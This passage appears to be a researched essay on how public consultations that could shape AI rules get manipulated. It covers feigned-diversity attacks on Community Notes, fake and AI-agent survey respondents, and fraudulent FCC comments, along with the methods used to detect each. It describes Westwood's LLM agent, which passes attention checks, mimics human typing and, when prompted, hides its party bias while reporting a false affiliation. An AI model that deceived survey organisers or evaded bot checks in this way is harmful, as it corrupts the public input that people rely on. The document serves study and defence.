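This is circular because the raters help produce the results the software uses to judge them. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the filter removed nearly all the indiscriminate bad raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12 percent of raters, they had shifted the outcomes so far that their ratings looked accurate, and the filter stopped catching them. It did worse against coordinated raters. Even when it removed a good portion of them, most of the people it removed were honest. Switching the filter off made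 little difference to the results.

Scoring contributors on their record of agreement also puts pressure on honest people. In September 2022 the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the final status of notes and falls when they don't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022 and found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre on average.

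Newcomers could have produced that shift without anyone changing their behaviour, but Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. Among them, the correlation between a rating and the match between the rater's and the note's viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53, as one would expect if people had begun to rate by what they thought would win. The evidence is observational, and Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, so other things changed for these users too.

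Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency instead of how often they agree with the outcome. Their method estimates how a person with a given viewpoint and leniency would rate a note, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to that estimate, even if they always disagree with the majority. In their tests, this predicted ratings better than X's method did. However, it might not help against a patient impostor, because an account that sticks rigidly to a fake viewpoint is very consistent, so it could gain weight.

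### Feigned diversity

People who only vote notes down don't have to disguise their views. Getting a weak note published is harder, because it needs support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues asked whether one group could supply both. The software infers a rater's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so an account that rates notes the way a conservative would is classed as conservative, whoever controls it. If a group builds up conservative records on some accounts and liberal records on others, then uses them all to support the same note, the software treats this as agreement across the political divide, which Selvam and colleagues call synthetic consensus.

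Selvam and colleagues tested the idea offline, on a copy of X's data from January 2025. They had 100 simulated accounts each rate 100 existing notes according to an assigned viewpoint. The accounts' positions on the viewpoint scale ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real raters. They then calculated how many more ratings from such accounts would push recent notes over the 0.40 line.

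Their main result is that fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7 percent of the notes that scored below the median, assuming the accounts can reach the extreme ends of the scale. Within the range that the simulated accounts had reached, the figure was 7.0 percent. Notes just below 0.40 were much easier to lift, and 27 percent of all notes below 0.40 could be lifted with so few ratings. None of the notes that scored under −0.05, where X labels a note "not helpful", could be. The attack therefore works best on middling notes that already have some support. The same method can take down notes that X has published.

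The calculation also showed that, in the model, a "not helpful" rating occasionally raises a note's score. For each note, the software in effect fits a straight line through the ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis, and takes the line's height at the neutral point as the score. If all the support comes from one moderate camp, a rejection from a more extreme rater on the same side tilts the line and raises it at the neutral point. In the first row of the table above, one such rejection by a rater at −1 would raise the score from 0.28 to 0.33.

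Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers ten accounts, each with a prepaid phone number at $3 a month, and ten ratings at about five cents of labour each. The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating records, which would add $50 at the same wage if each account rated 100 notes, as in the simulation, and did so by hand. Accounts must also be six months old before they can rate. But an attacker could reuse the accounts, spreading these costs over many notes.

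These figures apply only to the core model, which is all that Selvam and colleagues attacked. X also uses other safeguards. One checks for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way, so it works better the more an attacker reuses accounts. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. A third requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but accounts with feigned viewpoints meet that requirement almost automatically.

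X also added a safeguard because of this research. It recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X asked contributors to give, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the overall one. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. If X asked a random 1 percent of raters about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts to get ten into the sample. By the same cost model, the price per note would rise from about $30 to about $3,000.

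The hundredfold increase is an illustration, since Selvam and colleagues did not run their attack against the complete system. Selvam is a former intern on the Community Notes team, and four of the co-authors work on Community Notes at xAI. They disclose these ties, and their work has made public a weakness in their own product, but their account of how well the fixes work still needs an independent test.

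### What carries over to a consultation about AI

Meta's *Community Notes* uses three people who watch the same football videos to explain how viewpoints are inferred from ratings. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes as helpful and Maria rates all five as not helpful, so Maria probably sees football differently. Anyone can appear to share Maria's viewpoint by rating notes as she does. Inferred viewpoints can therefore be faked, just as a person can falsely declare themselves a conservative by ticking a box, although keeping up a false record takes more effort.

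An identity check would not solve the problem, because real people can also feign diversity. Ten friends, each with their own phone and one legitimate vote, could pretend to hold opposing viewpoints. A consultation that infers its groups from votes, as Polis does, can be deceived in the same way. A company that wanted a lenient rule in a chatbot's constitution could have its supporters answer the divisive questions in opposite ways and then agree on that rule. To the organisers, the rule would appear to unite opposed groups, which is what they are looking for.

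The comparison with X is weaker when a consultation happens only once. The organisers of Anthropic's public constitution had only a few dozen votes from each participant and no earlier record to compare them with, so they could not have looked for accounts that repeatedly worked together. An attacker would not have needed to protect an account's reputation for later use, either. On X, a bad note attracts new raters once it is public and may then be taken down. Participants in a consultation cannot correct a mistake this way after the consultation has closed and a developer has trained a model on its results.

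An attacker also has less information in a one-off consultation. X publishes each rating after 48 hours, so attackers can check how the software classifies their accounts and adjust. In a short consultation that publishes its votes only afterwards, they would have to guess which answers lead to which group, though some guesses would be easy. In the public constitution, the groups split on seed statements about individual liberty and the common good, so a participant could have picked a side without seeing any data.

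Even a consultation that ran for years could not simply adopt X's method of scoring raters. When people rate a fact-check, the eventual consensus is a rough guide to whether the note was accurate. A question such as whether a chatbot should put individual liberty first has no comparable outcome. Scoring participants on whether they agree with the result would reduce the influence of those with minority views, and the drift Alimohammadi and colleagues found suggests that some would hide those views to keep their standing.

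X's newest safeguard transfers better to open consultations, because it doesn't require participants to have a history or questions to have a correct answer. Organisers could also invite a random sample of the public, show both groups the same statements, and look closely at any principle that scores much higher among the volunteers. A coordinated group can flood the open part but has little control over who is invited. This would cost more than an open website alone, and it depends on real people answering the invitations.

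## Fake respondents in recruited panels, and why small groups are hit hardest

AI developers who consult the public tend to use online panels, not random samples. A panel is a pool of people who have signed up with a company to answer surveys for small payments. The organisers set quotas by country or demographic category, and the company fills them. The 1,002 participants in Anthropic's public constitution project came from such a panel.

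In 2025 OpenAI surveyed a sample of about the same size to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. They had to read English but could write in their own languages. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

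OpenAI then looked for changes that would narrow the largest gaps. In one procedure, a researcher drafted proposals after reading the responses, and in another, a model drafted them. Internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy and changes already under way. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

This review gave some protection against fake participants, as did OpenAI's decision to concentrate on preferences shared across the crowd. A handful of impostors among 1,000 people could not have changed those shared preferences much. But smaller groups were thinly represented. If a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 each on average. OpenAI says it might later write several sets of defaults for different perspectives, and a few dozen people could then represent a whole country. The announcement does not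 name a recruiting company or describe any identity checks, so readers cannot judge how many of those few dozen were genuine.

The Collective Intelligence Project has the same difficulty with Global Dialogues, its recurring online consultation about AI with people in many countries. A round of 1,000 participants spread evenly over 50 countries would include only 20 people from each.

### An AI respondent that passes the checks

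Survey researchers have long used attention checks to catch careless people and simple bots. A question might tell respondents to choose "strongly agree" whatever they think. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test whether these checks still work. One part of the program reads the survey page, including any images and video, and enters the answers with humanlike mouse movements, pauses and typing errors. The other part is a language model that chooses the answers. Most of the tests used OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the model receives the age, gender, race, education, income, home state and party of an invented person, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers. A single prompt of about 500 words tells it to answer as that person would.

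Westwood gave 20 attention checks to each of 300 of these invented people. They failed 10 of the 6,000 checks, a pass rate of 99.8 percent, and none claimed to have visited the moon. He also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7 percent of them, as an ordinary person would. Each completed survey cost about five cents to produce, and a survey typically pays $1.50.

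He then worked out how many fake answers it would take to mislead a poll, using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have pushed the new lead outside the margin of error. So few were needed because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is only 16 people, and each fake answer for the trailing candidate cuts it by one.

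In another experiment, Westwood used a couple of sentences in the prompt to tell the agents to favour one party in their answers but report their own party affiliation accurately. When the instruction favoured the Democrats, 99 percent of the agents chose the Democratic candidate for 2028, although about a quarter still described themselves as Republicans. A consultation looking for agreement between the parties would have counted those agents as Republicans who shared the Democrats' view. Feigned diversity of this kind can also deceive Community Notes.

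### How common AI respondents are

Passing one survey is easier than getting into a panel and staying there, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood tested only whether a fake respondent could pass a survey. Panel companies such as Prolific keep a lasting record of each member's behaviour and devices and look for accounts that act alike, so an attacker would need accounts with believable histories. Westwood's own account supports part of this objection, because he reports generating most of the answers directly from the language model, without the component that fills in web pages.

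Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code. He says he published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. PNAS, which had published his paper, rejected the reply from Rothschild and colleagues. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

Prolific also paid for a study led by its own Andrew Gordon. The preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The detector flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1 percent on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like those of old scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times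 more than the flagged answers did.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in testing, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. Even with no misses in 125 surveys, the true miss rate could still be about 2 percent, and those surveys came from only five agents. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that nobody else could verify the result because Prolific had not let outside researchers use the detector.

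Panel companies have responded differently. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) accepts that undetected agents could bias results, but treats the problem as solvable. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the threat is for now "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers use. He lists the company's defences, which include identity verification and more than 50 checks before a person can take part.

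The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents, on samples from seven platforms and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The in-person group showed how often each test wrongly flagged a human. Some tests were useless because more than 16 percent of this group failed them.

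Five tests worked well. The best one checked for typing that was too fast or too regular, and two others used instructions in transparent text that only software would read. In the in-person group, 2.4 percent of participants failed at least one of the five tests. The rate on Prolific was 6 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the in-person rate. It was 41 percent on MTurk and between 8.6 and 19.6 percent on the other five platforms. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text from elsewhere.

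The suspect responses changed the answer to a question about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in the in-person group. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. An organiser who had consulted only MTurk, and kept the flagged responses, would have reported that the public was far more accepting of this use of AI than the in-person group was.

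Six agents built by outside experts who did not know the tests failed. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, passed every test it attempted. The designer skipped reCAPTCHA, Google's bot check, because evading it would have broken the terms of use. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants received $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way.

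Someone who wants to change a chatbot's rules doesn't need to make money from the survey. Ten such responses would cost about $62, plus the price of the accounts and the designer's time. The main obstacles are getting accounts onto the panel and finding out what the tests are. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests. That advice is hard to reconcile with a public consultation's duty to explain its methods, though the organisers could publish the tests after it closes.

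Evidence of infiltration can also be unreliable. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suggested that one of their Prolific datasets contained bots accept that their markers, including response times, could not establish this.

Many real participants also use language models for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question. OpenAI used its participants' written explanations to test proposed changes to the Model Spec. If a chatbot wrote some of those explanations, OpenAI was partly testing the changes against a chatbot's answers instead of people's views.

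### Real people with false identities

Even a perfect bot detector would let through real people who lie about who they are. The psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. He explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that apparent bots are often people in other countries who know little English and want the payment.

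The two problems can occur together, and fake responses can then outnumber genuine ones in a survey of a small specialist group. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey launched in September 2025, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. They had promoted the survey through professional and social media networks, not a closed panel. The small number of people interested in podiatry research limited how many genuine responses the survey could receive, but not how many fake ones.

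Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has studied "bogus respondents" in opt-in surveys, whose participants volunteer online. Bogus respondents answer with as little effort as possible to collect rewards. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 experiment that asked respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with one rounds to zero, but 12 percent of respondents under 30 said they had one. So did 24 percent of those who described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 2 percent of non-Hispanic respondents.

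Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, but people who really are young or Hispanic are not unusually dishonest. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, offers two possible reasons for these false claims. Researchers particularly want these groups, so claiming to belong to one improves the chance of qualifying for a survey. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to answer yes to everything.

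Mercer's own survey of 11,114 people gives the second explanation some support. It had no demographic quotas, so respondents gained nothing by claiming to be Hispanic, although they could not have known that. Even so, 13 percent of self-described Hispanics and 10 percent of those who gave an age under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions, compared with 7 percent of the whole sample. The questionnaire's menu of birth years, which started at 2006 and ran backwards, may have contributed to the under-30 figure. Mercer found that inattentive respondents favour options near the top of a list, which in this menu were the birth years of young adults.

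Fake respondents can make a group appear to hold views that its real members don't. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked an identically worded question of a panel that it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses. In that panel, 3 percent of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group.

### Ten impostors in twenty places

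Suppose a consultation with 1,000 participants reserves 20 places for a small group, and impostors take 10 of them. The impostors make up 1 percent of the whole sample, so they can move overall approval of a rule by at most one percentage point, but they make up half of the small group's sample. If nine of the ten real members approve of a rule and none of the impostors does, the group's approval is measured as 45 percent instead of 90. If the organisers score each rule by its approval in the least favourable group, as Remesh does, the ten impostors can lower the rule's score for the whole consultation.

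Impostors who only want the payment can do the opposite damage without anyone intending it. Suppose only one of the ten real members approves of a rule, while all ten impostors agree with whatever they see. Measured approval rises from 10 percent to 55, and the organisers record majority support for a rule that nearly all the real members reject.

A larger quota does not help if impostors fill the same share of it. With 200 places and 100 impostors who all disapprove, 90 percent approval among the real respondents is still measured as 45 percent, and the smaller margin of error makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

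A few liars can also make up half of a small group. In the table's hypothetical example, 1,000 people reach the screening question and 2 percent of non-members falsely claim to belong. As before, 90 percent of real members approve of the rule and no impostor does.

| Group's true share of the 1,000 | Real members | Impostors | Impostors' share of the group | Approval reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
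| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 15% | 76% |
| 2% | 20 | about 20 | 49% | 45% |
| 1% | 10 | about 20 | 66% | 30% |

Anyone outside a group can falsely claim to belong to it, so a smaller group has fewer real members but about as many potential liars. The table also applies the same rate of lying to every group, but people will probably lie more about belonging to one they think the organisers are looking for.

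Filtering has to be very accurate to fix this. In the 20-place example, removing eight of the ten impostors and no real members raises the reading to 75 percent. The organisers would have to remove nine to get it above 80.

### Selecting people at random

The strongest defence is to invite people drawn at random from a list of names or addresses covering the whole population, instead of accepting volunteers. Mercer calls surveys recruited this way "generally immune" to bogus respondents, because nobody can volunteer for them. In a Pew study from 2023, 8 percent of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in panels recruited at random.

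If a consultation needed 1,000 participants from a country with 50 million addresses, and everyone it invited replied, an attacker would have to control about 500,000 addresses to get ten places. If only one person in ten replied, the organisers would have to send 10,000 invitations, and an attacker who always replied would need only about 50,000 addresses. Controlling that many is still much harder than opening ten panel accounts.

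Random selection controls who receives the invitation, but an invited person can still let a language model answer. It also misses people who are not on the list it draws from, such as those with no fixed address. For a consultation across 19 or 50 countries, the organisers would need a usable list in each country.

Random sampling is least practical for the groups that impostors damage most. A random sample of 1,000 people will include about 20 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population, but only about two members of a group that makes up 0.2 percent. Reaching 20 members of the smaller group would take a sample of about 10,000. Organisers may be tempted to fill those places with volunteers instead, but that lets impostors back in.

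Even a random sample can misidentify a very small group. Suppose a survey uses a yes/no question to identify a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. If 1 percent of respondents say yes to everything, about half of those who claim membership will not be members. Asking respondents to choose from a list, without revealing which option matters, would reduce this error.

### Checking volunteers

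Matching volunteers to an official list works much less well than random selection. Mercer asked respondents for their names and addresses so he could look them up in a commercial database of registered voters. Only 49 percent agreed, and he found a match for 73 percent of those. This removed 64 percent of the sample, and the remaining data were slightly worse. The share who answered yes to at least ten questions rose from 7 to 12 percent, and among those under 30 it rose from 10 to 25 percent.

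Most of the people who refused to identify themselves seem to have been genuine. Only 3 percent of them gave ten or more yes answers, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched, possibly somebody else's. Even honest people could not pass if they weren't registered to vote.

Trap questions did better in the same survey. Mercer asked about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as using an invented social network called Fizzypress or visiting the International Space Station. Excluding the 18 percent who said yes to at least one cut the share with ten or more yes answers to 1 percent. An automated screening service cut it to 2 percent, but would have turned away nearly half the sample. These methods catch careless people, but Westwood's agent avoided similar traps, and so would a person who lies only about belonging to a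 group. Westwood also warns that harder puzzles would exclude people with less education and those answering in a second language, many of whom may belong to the groups that a quota is supposed to include.

Identity checks go further. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood argues that the technology to verify human participation exists and that only the will to use it is missing. In the paper itself, he is more cautious about checks like those Uber uses to confirm a driver's identity, because they raise privacy concerns and cannot guarantee that the person who passes the check is the one who answers the survey.

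Meeting participants in person solves that last problem, because staff can watch them answer. But participants have to travel and find the time, which is hardest for carers, shift workers and people with limited mobility. A video call avoids the travel but requires a camera, a good connection and somewhere private to talk. The call would have to be a live conversation, since Westwood's agent could already answer questions about recorded video.

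An identity document is also little help in verifying membership of most groups. It can confirm a person's age and often their nationality, but not that they are deaf, belong to a religious minority or rarely use chatbots. Proof-of-personhood schemes have the same limitation. Medical records might prove a disability, but many disabled people will not want to show them to an AI company. Proving membership could be dangerous for an undocumented migrant, or for a gay person in a country that punishes homosexuality.

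Community bodies can sometimes vouch for people without such documents. A deaf club knows its members, so an impostor would find it much harder to fool the club than to tick a box. But vouching has a weakness that Douceur identified in computer networks, where enough dishonest members can admit any number of fakes. Vouching also gives the club's leaders power over who takes part, and they may prefer members who agree with them. People who have fallen out with the club, or never joined one, lose their chance to be heard.

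Organisers can limit that power by asking for a long list of members and drawing names from it at random. If a club lists 400 people and 40 of them are fake, a draw of 20 will contain two fakes on average. If 90 percent of the real members approve and none of the fakes do, measured approval would be 81 percent, far closer to the truth than 45. The club's leaders could still leave their critics off the list. To check for this, the organisers could recruit a few club members through a random sample of the public and compare their answers with those of the members drawn from the list, though with so few people they would notice only a large difference.

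## Fake comments to US regulators in 2017 and 2025, and how they were detected

US regulators depend on open comment procedures, which, unlike a panel company, have no control over who takes part. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) explains that an agency proposing a rule usually has to let anyone send in "data, views, or arguments" and then consider the relevant points. Agencies consult on AI in the same way. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) counts 13,698 comments in 40 federal dockets, or consultation files, that were strongly related to AI and led to a government response.

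Few people follow federal rulemaking, so trade associations and advocacy groups recruit many of the commenters and supply their text. Officials say the substance of comments matters and the number doesn't, but BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* points out that agencies often publish tallies, so a large number of comments can pass for evidence of what consumers or local residents want. A supporter of the 2017 decision described below told Education Week (2018) that the process "is not meant to be straw polling". In his view, even genuine comments mostly measure how well interest groups mobilise their base.

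Like these regulators, an AI company that opened its chatbot's rules to public comment would have to ask how many of the named commenters exist and how many of them agree with the comments submitted under their names.

### Who paid in 2017, and who wrote

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed it on all broadband companies in 2015. In spring 2017 its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal the rules and asked for comments. The FCC received about 22 million, compared with nearly 4 million in the previous round in 2014. It repealed the rules that December.

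After a long investigation, New York Attorney General Letitia James reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The figures in the table come from BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake* and Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

| Source of the fake comments | Position | Number |
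|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | Repeal the rules | over 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old college student using automated software | Keep the rules | 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Keep the rules | 1.6 million |

Fierce Network attributes 9.3 million fake comments to the student, a figure that seems to combine the last two rows. On either count, the two sides had similar numbers of fakes, and only about 4 million comments could be genuine.

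Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Charter, Comcast and Cox, ran the industry's repeal campaign. According to Fierce Network, it spent about $8.2 million, mostly contributed by three of the largest broadband companies. A little more than half went on finding commenters, or roughly 50 cents for each fake comment. The comments would help provide "cover" for the repeal, according to an internal planning document that Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* quotes from the Attorney General's findings.

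Broadband for America paid for the services of lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details, and did not forge the comments itself. Some of the contact details came from people who had entered online sweepstakes or claimed gift cards, MediaPost reports. The lead generators were supposed to ask people whether they wanted to comment, but the Attorney General found that six of them committed fraud.

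In one case, Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The firm said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from a comment campaign a year earlier. BuzzFeed News had already identified the firm as LCX Digital.

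This chain protected the people at the top. The Attorney General found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but she had no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. Law&Crime reports that she therefore did not find that the companies or their lobbying firm had broken New York law. A lawyer for the political consultancy said its vendors had assured it that they checked every name and address against public databases.

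The lead generators paid instead, with Fluent agreeing to pay $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000. SHOOTonline reports that LCX Digital and two other firms agreed to pay $615,000 in a later settlement. The total is about $5 million, not much more than the industry had spent on finding commenters.

The fake comments may not have changed the decision. The FCC, which had a Republican majority, voted 3–2 along party lines for repeal. In 2014, an advocacy group called American Commitment submitted nearly 800,000 comments and claimed a "landslide" against net neutrality, but the FCC, which then had a Democratic majority, still voted 3–2 for strong rules. But the planning document suggests that the industry wanted the comments more to make the decision look popular than to persuade the commissioners.

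### Finding copies and templates

The simplest test for a coordinated campaign is to look for identical comments. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, did this with a hash function, which turns each text into a short code (HackerNoon, 2017). Identical texts produce the same code, so a computer can count copies without comparing every pair of comments. Kao found 2,955,182 different texts among more than 22 million comments.

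Changing one letter changes the code and defeats this test, so the next step is to measure how similar two texts are. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* scored pairs of comments from 0 to 1 and treated any pair that scored at least 0.95 as the same. By this standard, only 6 percent of the comments, about 1.3 million, were unique.

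Kao also compared the comments by meaning. He used software that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts. He averaged the lists for all the words in each comment, then ran an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of comments with similar averages. It found nearly 150.

Almost no two comments in the largest cluster in favour of repeal were the same, but they all made the same argument in the same order. One contained the sentence "Obama's policy to take over the web is a betrayal of net neutrality". Others had "the previous administration" in place of Obama, or "control the Internet" in place of "take over the web". Kao wrote out the sentence pattern with the alternatives at each position, searched for every comment that fitted it, and found 1.3 million.

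A program can produce this many different texts from very little material. A template with ten gaps and four possible phrases for each gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. But they all have the same meaning, so the comments still look similar when software compares their meanings.

After removing duplicates and clusters, Kao had fewer than 800,000 comments left. He read a random 1,000 of them and found only three that clearly supported repeal, so he estimated that 99.7 percent of these "organic" comments favoured net neutrality. That figure can't be generalised to the public because it covers only people who wrote their own comments and leaves out every real supporter of either side who signed a form letter. Kao disclosed that he had once worked as a law clerk for an FCC commissioner who supported net neutrality.

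### Timing, addresses and stolen data

Text matching shows that comments share an origin, but not whether the people named on them agreed to send them. To find that out, investigators looked at how the comments had arrived.

Pew found that the FCC received at least 25,000 comments in a single second on more than 100 occasions. On 24 May 2017, for example, 86,237 variations on the anti-neutrality template arrived at 7:18:04 p.m. Nobody could get that many people to submit comments in the same second, so software must have filed them.

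However, the largest burst of comments supported net neutrality. On 19 July, 475,482 arrived in one second, and almost all were versions of a letter on the well-known campaign site battleforthenet.com, where supporters could sign and send it. The FCC accepted bulk uploads in 2017, so an organisation could collect signatures for weeks and submit them together. Pew's researchers say there is nothing inherently wrong with that, and that a third party could have copied the letter and submitted it without the site's involvement.

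The times when people supposedly signed are more revealing than the times when their letters arrived. LCX Digital had also supplied more than 17,000 letters to Texas legislators in 2017, supporting subsidies for private schooling and homeschooling. In its data, people were as likely to sign at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., whereas a genuine campaign should get fewer signatures at night, when most people are asleep. The data also listed 11 signatories in Keene, Texas, whose IP addresses all belonged to a company in New York that runs Major League Baseball's online services.

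The best evidence about the FCC comments came from comparing their contact details with stolen data. BuzzFeed News obtained records of bulk uploads and checked large samples of the email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a website that lists addresses exposed in data breaches. In one group of 1.9 million comments from Media Bridge, a political consultancy that had hired LCX Digital, 94 percent of the addresses appeared in a single breach at the company Modern Business Solutions.

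Media Bridge denied any fraud and pointed out that it had filed the comments openly under its own name. It argued that a high match rate suggested the people were real, since most Americans' details have been stolen at some point. That would explain why many addresses appeared in some breach, but not why they appeared in the Modern Business Solutions data. No other major uploader's addresses overlapped with that data by more than 50 percent.

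BuzzFeed News also checked 100 random comments from Media Bridge and found the same pattern in the names and street addresses. One address had underscores instead of spaces in both the breach and the comment. The comments from "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, and from several politicians who had written nothing, also matched the breach exactly. Nearly all of the remaining 6 percent matched a different source. About 100,000 people had supposedly commented on television set-top boxes a year before, and 99.9 percent of their names and addresses reappeared in the net neutrality docket. In a real campaign, some of those people would have moved, lost interest or died.

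The student's comments were more obviously fake. Nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments in favour of net neutrality used email addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com, which provides temporary mailboxes. Many gave a plausible name but a street that doesn't exist in the town listed.

Filters based on these clues don't all remove the same fakes, so the choice of filter can change which side appears to have the majority. A filter for temporary mailboxes removes the student's fakes but not the industry's, most of which used real people's details. The data company Emprata, whose figures RCR Wireless cites in an article from the industry's side, identified 7.75 million comments from the temporary mailboxes. After it removed suspect and duplicate comments, the majority shifted towards repeal. Kao removed copies and templates and found almost unanimous support for net neutrality.

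### Asking the supposed authors

The most direct test is to ask the people named on the comments whether they wrote them. According to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017), the Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 supposed commenters, and 72 percent said they had not posted the comments. Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000 and quoted each person's comment back to them. Among those who replied, 88 percent of the people whose comments supported the repeal of net neutrality denied submitting them, compared with 4 percent of those whose comments supported keeping it.

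The figure of 450,000 counts everyone who was asked, including those who didn't answer. Kao, who also led the data work on this survey, warned on HackerNoon that the results were preliminary, that the team had not yet written up its methods, and that the two sides had replied at very different rates. Most replies came from supporters of net neutrality.

Non-response can greatly distort such a survey. Suppose an organiser writes to 1,000 supposed authors, 200 reply, and 20 of them deny having written the comment. Denials make up 10 percent of the replies, but the true share of fake comments could be as low as 2 percent if everyone who didn't reply had written theirs, or as high as 82 percent if none of them had. People whose names were stolen may be angry and answer at once, or they may mistake the message for spam and delete it. The gap between 88 and 4 percent is so large that it almost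 certainly reflects a real difference, but neither number is a good estimate of how many comments were fake.

The 4 percent figure is especially misleading because the Attorney General later found 9.3 million fake comments supporting net neutrality. The survey missed them because it could reach only people with working email addresses, and messages to invented addresses bounced. Asking the supposed commenters whether they wrote the comments can expose stolen identities but not invented ones.

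An agency could email each commenter a link to confirm the comment before counting it. This would have stopped most of the industry's fakes, since the emails would have gone to the real owners of the addresses. Someone who controls the mailboxes could still confirm fake comments, so the agency would also have to reject temporary addresses. The FCC's form was supposed to verify email addresses, but Pew's researchers could confirm that this happened for only 3 percent of the comments.

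### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have added initial fees of $100 to each gas furnace and $50 to each gas water heater, and set rising sales targets for zero-emission appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

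The board received tens of thousands of emails opposing the rules, and rejected them by seven votes to five. Items on its agenda usually attract a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* later established, from public records and the district's staff, that more than 20,000 of the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

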